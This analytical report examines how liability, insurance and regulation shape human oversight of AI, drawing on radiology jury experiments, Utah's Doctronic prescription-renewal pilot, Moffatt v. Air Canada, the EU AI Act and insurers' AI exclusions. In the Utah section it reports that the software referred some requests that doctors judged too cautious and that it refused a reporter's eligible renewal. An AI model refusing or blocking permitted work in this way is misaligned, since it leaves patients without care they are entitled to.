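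But the radiologist can read each scan without the AI and look again only when the AI disagrees. If it disagrees on one scan in ten, the average cost falls to 80 cents. The saving stays at $4.10, because the AI disagreed in every lawsuit of this kind, so the radiologist can truthfully say that he looked twice.

The saving also depends on the size of the average payment. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* gives a national average of $344,197 for radiology since 2010, which would reduce the saving to about $3.10 a scan. Becker's ASC's *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty’s malpractice claims* reports an average settlement of $1.5 million, but that figure comes from lawsuits in a legal database, which can leave out many smaller claims.

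The estimate leaves out any bleeds that the second look catches, the only benefit a patient would care about. A hospital may also cut its liability without anyone looking again. In the earlier experiment, telling participants that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms lowered support for the patient by 24 points in the brain-bleed case, slightly more than the second reading did. Keeping a record of false alarms costs almost nothing per scan, but it would help less in defending a doctor who had overruled more accurate software.

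### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

An earlier experiment, about a doctor prescribing a cancer drug, also found that people judge doctors more kindly when the doctors agree with the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to read about a doctor whose AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, with 1,202 Americans in the final analysis.

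| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose the patient received | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Large dose, accepted | Large | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Large dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Large | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The doctor who rejected the standard dose was judged most harshly, but he had gone against both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. For both the standard and the large dose, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023.

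The public may have become less impressed by AI over those three years. But the benefit of giving the standard dose also shrank, from 0.68 points to 0.29, so the later participants may just have reacted less to the details of the story.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who accepted standard advice higher (6.03) than one who rejected it (5.31). Leaving the decision to experts would probably not remove the incentive to agree with the AI.

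### From mock verdicts to real payments

Real juries side with radiologists much more often than these participants did. In the insurers' records, 4% of claims went to trial, and the radiologist won 87% of those. In Bernstein's first experiment, most participants sided with the patient even when the story didn't mention AI.

Part of the gap arises because insurers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so fewer of those reach a jury. The participants also judged the case alone, from a short text, without hearing an expert defend the radiologist. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists lose, but a better one to whether a particular fact, such as a second reading, helps or hurts the defence.

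That fact could affect settlements too, because both sides bargain with a possible verdict in mind. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of winning $1 million at trial. Ignoring legal costs, the insurer should be willing to settle for up to $300,000. If evidence of a second reading cuts the patient's chance to 21%, that limit falls to $210,000. But settlements will change only if lawyers on both sides believe that jurors care about the second reading, and nobody has yet shown this effect in real settlements, most of which are private.

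Both of Bernstein's experiments used the same brain-bleed story, so the benefit of reading twice may not extend to other diseases. The second experiment did not test a case in which the AI also missed the bleed.

### Whether the doctor makes the diagnosis safer

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. With AI, they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician's reading without it was right.

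The researchers attributed those 132 errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. Some may have been ordinary inconsistency. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, compared with 1.7% in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

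The clinicians nevertheless made the software safer. The AI alone was right in 90.9% of the readings, 5.5 percentage points less than the clinicians using it. They avoided about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and gave a wrong answer in only 0.6% of readings when the AI was right. The conditions favoured careful oversight, because the researchers showed the clinicians how confident the AI was in each diagnosis and warned them not to rely on it completely.

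Radiologists became far less accurate when they were given wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong so often, but the result shows that qualified radiologists may miss many of an AI's errors once they trust it.

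Radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's answer could defer to it less, since they have already committed to a view. Bernstein's group expects this effect, but its experiment measured only jurors' opinions.

Several European countries have two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so researchers can test in ordinary practice what happens when software takes over part of the work. The first three rows below come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), the fourth from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), and the last from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

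| Study | What the researchers compared | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Change in radiologists' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Radiologists with AI, mostly one per scan, against standard reading | 6.1 against 5.1 | 44% less |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists with AI against radiologists without it | 6.7 against 5.7 | not given |
| Danish programme | Two readers with AI against earlier practice | 8.2 against 7.0 | 33.5% less |
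| GEMINI, Britain | AI workflow against two radiologists | about 1 more | up to 31% less |
| Google's AI, Britain | AI alone against the first radiologist | 9.33 against 7.54 | not applicable |

The Swedish trial and the GEMINI study are good evidence that software can replace much of the second radiologist's work without missing more cancers. They do not show that a hospital could also remove the first radiologist, because people still read the scans in both studies.

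The study of Google's AI comes closer to testing that. The researchers ran the software on 115,973 past mammograms and checked which women developed cancer over 39 months. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but it would also have raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The study did not test whether a radiologist using the software would have outperformed the software alone, as the clinicians did with knee scans.

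When the researchers tried Google's system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that they had to adjust its warning threshold. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time might never notice such a shift, but someone tracking the software's results across thousands of women probably would. As the software improves, that person may prevent more harm than a second look at each scan, though hospitals got no credit for employing such a person in any of the jury experiments.

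### What patients pay extra for

Some American imaging chains charge women extra for a more thorough mammogram reading, and their advertising focuses on the AI. RadNet, the largest, introduced its programme in 2023 at $60 and later cut the price to $40. Rayus also charges $40, and SimonMed charges $50 for a version with a risk assessment, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*.

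Of 747,604 women screened at ten practices over a year, 36% chose to pay for AI analysis of their mammograms, according to RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024). By late 2025 the share at RadNet had passed 45%, according to a transcript of the company's investor call published by StatementDog (2025). RadNet earned about $4 million from the programme in the first quarter of 2025, equivalent to roughly 100,000 women paying $40 each.

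This shows a willingness to pay for checking, but not for a human checker, because a radiologist reads every mammogram anyway and the software in these programmes checks the radiologist. In the RSNA study's programme, an expert radiologist also reviewed the scan whenever the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. The $40 therefore bought the software and, for some women, another doctor's opinion, and nobody priced the two separately.

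The women who paid were 43% more likely to have a cancer detected. The researchers attributed 21 points of that to the programme and the rest to higher-risk women being more likely to enrol. If radiologists normally find five cancers per 1,000 women, the programme finds about one more, and the 1,000 women pay $40,000 in total fees. The women who paid were also 21% more likely to be called back for further imaging. The study's lead and senior authors work for DeepHealth, the RadNet subsidiary that makes the company's software, and they acknowledge that only a randomised trial could fully remove the effect of who chose to enrol.

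A patient can't judge the quality of the extra reading, so she has to trust what the company says about the software, much as the buyer of an audit relies on the auditor's reputation. At least one company markets an AI analysis of cancer risk directly to consumers, according to WFSU's *AI tools for predicting breast cancer risk are heading straight to consumers* (2026).

Women pay for the AI reading themselves because insurers generally don't cover it. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* (2026), the physician Amy Patel worries that this will widen inequalities in care. RadNet says some medical groups in Southern California now include the AI reading in their members' health plans. Their patients will get the extra check even if they would not have paid $40 for it.

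## Utah's automated prescription renewals: insurance in place of a doctor's review

In January 2026, Utah began letting Doctronic, a health technology company from New York, use AI to renew residents' prescriptions. The state is testing whether software can do this routine medical job without a doctor checking each decision. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the software and hopes eventually to stop having doctors approve every renewal.

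### What the state agreed not to enforce

A prescription for a long-term drug, such as a blood pressure pill, runs out after a set number of refills, and a licensed prescriber has to renew it. Software that renewed prescriptions alone would be practising medicine without a licence, so Utah had to set some rules aside. In October 2025, the state and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah will not penalise Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals if the company keeps to the agreed safeguards, but patients can still sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

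Every prescription carries a doctor's name, but if that doctor never looks at a renewal, her oversight is nominal. The state agreed not to discipline doctors who rely on the software and whose only role is to have their names on the renewals it issues. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these doctors as unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

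### How a renewal works

The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that records prescriptions. The software then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and whether the drug still works. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

About 190 drugs are eligible, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes doubtful cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug, but the software refused and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video.

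Renewals originally cost $4 each, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore. By July 2026, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) listed them as free for now.

### Whether doctors still review renewals

News reports often describe the pilot as if doctors had already left. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, describes an AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor, and EMARKETER reported that doctors take part only when there is some uncertainty. Doctronic tells patients that a doctor does not need to approve each renewal. State documents describe three phases:

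- **Phase 1:** a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2:** the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
- **Phase 3:** doctors review a sample, which the original agreement set at 5–10% a month.

The pilot was in Phase 1 in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in Phase 1 seven months after the launch. So for at least seven months, patients had both a doctor's review and whatever protection the insurance provides.

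Phase 1 was originally due to end after 250 patients. The state now requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs before the office can let that group move past Phase 1. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes similar pilots that the state has approved for other companies, including Legion, Nolla and August AI.

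### What the reviewing doctors changed

The state published results from the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the software did | What the doctors decided |
|---|---|
| Recommended 720 renewals | The first doctor approved about 655 and wanted more information on about 65. A second doctor approved about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither approved. |
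| Passed 280 requests to a doctor | Doctors agreed with about 193 of these referrals and found about 87 too cautious. |

Some of the 65 disputed cases probably contained real problems. Doctors wanted more information on 9% of the software's recommendations overall, but the second doctor agreed with the first in about a third of the disputed cases. If the disputes had reflected only doctors' differing habits, the second doctor should have objected far less often.

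No one reviewed the other 655 renewals a second time, so any mistakes that both the software and the first doctor missed would not appear in the results. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned Utah's medical board that doctors may trust a computer's recommendation too readily, and that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another.

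### Where the 99.2% figure comes from

Doctronic advertises that doctors agreed with its treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. EMARKETER reported this as agreement on renewals, but the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, but the treatments could still match because different illnesses often call for the same treatment.

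An urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, but a renewal depends on what has changed since a doctor prescribed the drug. The pilot's own 91% figure is therefore a better guide to how often doctors accept the software's renewals.

Even perfect agreement in 500 cases would be weak evidence about rare harm. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 cases, a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none. The chance would be 78% for the 250 renewals that each drug group needs to leave Phase 1.

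### What is known about the malpractice policy

Doctronic told Marketplace that its malpractice policy for AI is the first of its kind (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). The company's page for patients mentions the insurance but doesn't name the insurer or give the policy's payout limit or conditions. Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry insurance that covers AI or to self-insure by paying claims from their own money. The state's published guidance gives no minimum amount of coverage.

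An insurance policy's limit matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one fault can injure many patients in the same way. If a fault caused $100,000 of harm to each of 50 patients, a policy with a $1 million limit would cover a fifth of their losses. Doctronic would owe the rest and might not have the money to pay it.

A malpractice policy also pays only what the company is legally liable for. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals. The state later listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot, and it now prohibits companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical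 harm. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

### How insurance can replace a doctor

A patient who trusts an insurer to pay for any harm has less reason to care whether a doctor reviews her prescription renewal. The company can then reassure her with its insurance policy instead of a doctor's review, much as investors value an auditor who can afford to compensate them for losses.

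Whether this is dangerous depends on how much of the harm the insurer pays for. If the insurer pays for all the harm and sets its premiums to match, the company has reason to keep any review that prevents more harm than it costs. If few harms lead to a payment, the company, like the invented claims firm, may save money by dropping such a review.

Because of the insurance policy, the patient may then accept a change that leaves her worse off. Money also can't fully make up for a stroke or a death, so she could reasonably want a doctor to review her renewal even if the insurer paid every claim.

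The policy could still help patients judge the software's quality. An insurer's willingness to risk its own money after examining the software would be some evidence that the software is safe, and a company with poor software would find such cover expensive. But patients or their advisers would need to know who the insurer is and how much it has promised to pay.

### How the makers of eye-screening software accept liability

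Software that screens for diabetic eye disease has a longer record of working without a doctor. Digital Diagnostics sells a system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading them. The Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. In that trial, the system correctly identified about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who did not.

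Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as approved. This helps sell the system, since a family doctor who can't interpret retinal photographs would be reluctant to take responsibility for its diagnosis. The clinic remains responsible for treating the patient.

Doctronic's patients have weaker protection. Before launch, the company tested its software on urgent-care cases, not in a trial of renewals, and its initial terms denied liability. A doctor's name is still on each prescription, so an injured patient may have to argue over whether the doctor or the company was at fault. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has asked developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability for its failures, but it still objects to Utah's pilot. EMARKETER reports that the association considers the lack of a doctor's input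 a real risk to patients and doctors, which insurance would not remove.

### The dispute over ordinary renewals

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

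The state makes a broader defence in its May memo, arguing that in ordinary practice a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little individual review of recent tests. It admits that precise national data are scarce. Utah also lets pharmacists give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The state concedes in the memo that missing information matters most for long-term illness, the kind of care Doctronic provides. It has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of eligible drugs.

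If doctors often renew prescriptions after only a cursory review, software doesn't have to be very good to match them. Agreement with doctors would then be a weak test of safety, because doctors who are used to approving requests quickly may approve the software's recommendations just as quickly.

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis because many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions change little. She also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care. A patient's regular doctor might not learn of a renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company sends the data to Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

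Changes followed some of Mello's criticisms, which may have prompted them. She objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing results. It has since started an independent evaluation and published some results.

### What a doctor's review would have to be worth

Suppose a doctor costs $160 an hour and takes three minutes to review a renewal, so each review costs $8. At a price of $4, Doctronic would lose money on every renewal in Phase 1. If doctors checked only one renewal in ten, the average cost of review would fall to 80 cents. Reviewing the first 250 renewals in a drug group would cost $2,000, which Doctronic has good reason to pay because it would then need fewer doctors.

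A patient might pay the $8 for a review herself if it prevented enough harm. In the five-month results, about 3% of the renewals that the software recommended had neither doctor's approval. A review that stops that share is worth $8 if those renewals would have cost patients at least $267 each on average. That seems plausible for a blood thinner and much less so for an allergy pill. The delay to some patients who need their medicine also lowers the review's value.

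A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39, which is $35 more than the original price of a renewal. By the same reasoning, the visit would have to save about $1,170 for each renewal it stopped, though the doctor can also change the dose or notice another illness. Some patients can instead message their regular doctor and pay nothing, because American doctors often do this work unpaid. For these patients, Doctronic's advantage is speed. Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes. The state's memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Their alternative may be a paid visit.

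Pavelle describes repeat use of the service as "off the charts". That doesn't show that patients would accept software alone, because a doctor was reviewing these renewals and by July patients were paying nothing.

Phase 2 should produce better evidence, because Doctronic will then have to report how often patients ask for a human. The state says patients in all its pilots can consult a doctor for free, although Doctronic's page lists the $39 video visit. If few patients ask for a doctor when it's free, few are likely to pay $8 for one.

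## Chatbots and AI agents: company liability, insurance exclusions and customer demand

Every prescription that Doctronic renews carries a doctor's name, but companies usually don't put anyone's name on their chatbots' answers to customers. Explaining fares or refunds doesn't take a licence, so the law seldom requires a person to check the answers, and a company can weigh the cost of a reviewer against the cost of mistakes. A dispute over two Canadian plane tickets shows how little a mistake can cost.

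### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because a close relative has died. According to its chatbot, customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after the trip.

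Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "remarkable" and ruled that the airline is responsible for everything on its website.

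Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the ruling add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt probably got $10 too little.)

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care, carelessly made a misleading statement, and caused them a loss because they reasonably relied on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline did not explain why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance.

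A company is also generally liable for its employees' mistakes at work, so Air Canada would probably have owed the same money if an employee had given Moffatt the same answer. An airline that has an employee check its chatbot's answers still has to pay for the errors the employee misses. Tesla, by contrast, paid only part of the compensation in the Benavides case because the jury put most of the fault on the driver, who was a customer.

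A human reviewer can therefore lower the airline's liability by preventing mistakes or by helping it prove that it was careful. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had tested it. Records of an employee checking the chatbot's answers against the fare rules would have given it a better defence. If that defence had succeeded, though, Moffatt would have lost the same amount of money and received no compensation.

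Having people available to customers is not enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could claim it after the trip. The call did not correct the chatbot's mistake, presumably because the employee did not know what the chatbot had written.

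### Checking every conversation or fixing the chatbot

Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 contains a mistake as expensive as Moffatt's, and that one in 100 of the affected customers goes to a tribunal and wins $812. The airline's expected liability per conversation is then

**0.001 × 0.01 × $812 ≈ 0.8 cents**

At $30 an hour, an employee who spends two minutes reading a conversation costs the airline $1. Even if every affected customer won $812, the airline's liability would average 81 cents a conversation, so reading every conversation would cost more than it saved.

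Correcting the chatbot once is much cheaper. If all the mistakes come from one wrong answer about bereavement fares, and an employee takes an hour to find and fix it, the correction costs $30. The airline saves that much in liability after about 3,700 conversations, while customers save it after about 46, because the mistakes cost them an average of 65 cents per conversation. Air Canada planned such a correction only after Moffatt complained, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

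Rewriting its contract terms may cost a company even less. Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal the relevant pages, so the case did not settle whether such terms would have protected the airline. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Where courts enforce terms like these, a human reviewer saves the company little or nothing in damages.

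### Compulsory oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not that oversight is profitable. Article 14 covers how suppliers design these systems, and Article 26 covers the companies that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

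The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that wants to avoid the cost of oversight therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

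A chatbot that answers questions about fares would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the classification depends on what a company uses the system for. The same kind of chatbot could be ordinary when it answers employees' general questions and high-risk when it assesses someone's creditworthiness.

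Proving that oversight is real may be difficult even where the law requires it. IAPP finds that companies often point to an organisational chart, which can show who is in charge of the software but not whether that person has had time to look at it. Article 14 also does little about people's tendency to trust software too much. The European Commission's text only requires suppliers to make it possible for overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. A company can document a training session or an on-screen warning much more easily than it can show that its staff disagree with the software when they should.

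### How the new product liability rules change the calculation

Companies that break the AI Act face fines, but the act does not provide compensation for the people they harm. The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that come onto the market after 8 December.

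The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. Manufacturers have to pay for harm from a defect without any proof that they were careless, and a company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
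- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage

Once a person proves a defect, courts must also presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

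A good reviewer saves a manufacturer more money when injured people can prove their cases more easily. Suppose an AI product injures one user in 100,000, the average harm is €50,000, and one injured person in ten can prove a case. The manufacturer's expected liability is 5 cents per user. If the presumptions allow half of the injured people to win, it rises to 25 cents. A reviewer who prevents half of the injuries would save the manufacturer 2.5 cents per user under the old rules and 12.5 cents under the new ones. If the review costs 10 cents per user, the new rules turn it from a loss into a small profit.

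Proof of care helps a manufacturer less under the directive than it would have helped Air Canada. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it checked as carefully as its competitors. It also remains liable for defects caused by its own later software updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Having a person check the product once, before launch, therefore gives the manufacturer limited protection.

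Courts could also treat Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as a mandatory safety rule. They would then have to presume a defect when such a system injures someone and its overseers had no way to stop it, provided the rule aims to prevent that kind of injury. A company's misuse of the system would not trigger this presumption, because the company's duties under Article 26 concern its own conduct, not the product.

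The directive also requires a manufacturer to compensate the injured person in full even if someone else's mistake contributed to the damage. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed Dillon Angulo and Naibel Benavides Leon's family all of the compensation in the Benavides case instead of a third, although national law might let Tesla recover part of it from the driver. A manufacturer could still owe less if the injured person was the inattentive driver.

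The directive would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data that people do not use solely for work. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, but not money lost through bad advice alone. A customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on national contract or negligence law. Companies cannot use contract terms to avoid liability under the directive, but it would not affect terms like JPMorgan's when a client loses only money.

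European politicians are debating whether to go further. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green MEP who supports stricter treatment compared AI to a phone charger, which nobody calls innovative when it explodes.

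### The exclusions American insurers have prepared

Many business insurance policies never mentioned AI, so they may cover its mistakes by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick describes a shift towards explicit terms, which exclude AI more often than they cover it. Many of the exclusions use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk.

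ISO's three exclusions for generative AI change the commercial general liability policy, a common policy that pays when a business injures someone, damages property or causes "personal and advertising injury", such as libel. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each exclusion.

| ISO form | Part of the policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
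|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A chatbot built on a language model fits this definition.

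The exclusions do not reward human oversight. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (CG 40 48, 2025) removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for material a person has checked. A company could lose its cover for a libellous AI-written advertisement whether its lawyer approved the text or nobody read it before publication.

These three forms probably would not have mattered to Air Canada, since Moffatt suffered no injury or property damage. Errors and omissions insurance is more relevant because it covers financial losses from professional mistakes. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an AI exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors and people who manage money for others. The exclusion removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The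 Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) calls Berkley's definition of AI extraordinarily broad.

Insurance Journal reports that Berkley's exclusion also applies to a company's policies and procedures on AI. If a client sued the company for supervising its AI badly, the insurer therefore might not pay for that claim either.

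### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers usually have to file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. An insurer that files an exclusion can add it to policies later but doesn't have to. AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had filed exclusions for generative AI but had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

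State regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a review of over 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January and late April. Exclusions made up 38% of the filings, twice as many as extensions of cover. But the review was not limited to AI, so it can't show how many companies have lost cover for their chatbots.

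*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to using them. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that one such exclusion, CG 40 47, is beginning to appear on policies. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another from an actual policy, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured company's use of generative AI. The firm advises customers to negotiate, since insurers may change the wording if asked.

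Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects exclusions to spread quickly but thinks competition may hold some insurers back, because almost every business now uses AI and would find a policy that excludes it less attractive. There is no leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions. A company might argue, for example, that a loss arose from its employee's decision and not from the AI draft she approved.

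Insurers have reason to worry about AI-related lawsuits, which rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. But 11.9% of the cases were patent claims, many of them about how companies build AI systems. A person who checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them could not prevent those.

### What an exclusion does to the value of a reviewer

Excluding AI from an insurance policy can give a company a stronger reason to check its AI. At the hypothetical claims firm, review saves $3 a case. If an insurer covers AI and charges every firm the same premium, the insurer keeps that saving. With an exclusion, the firm keeps it because it pays its own damages.

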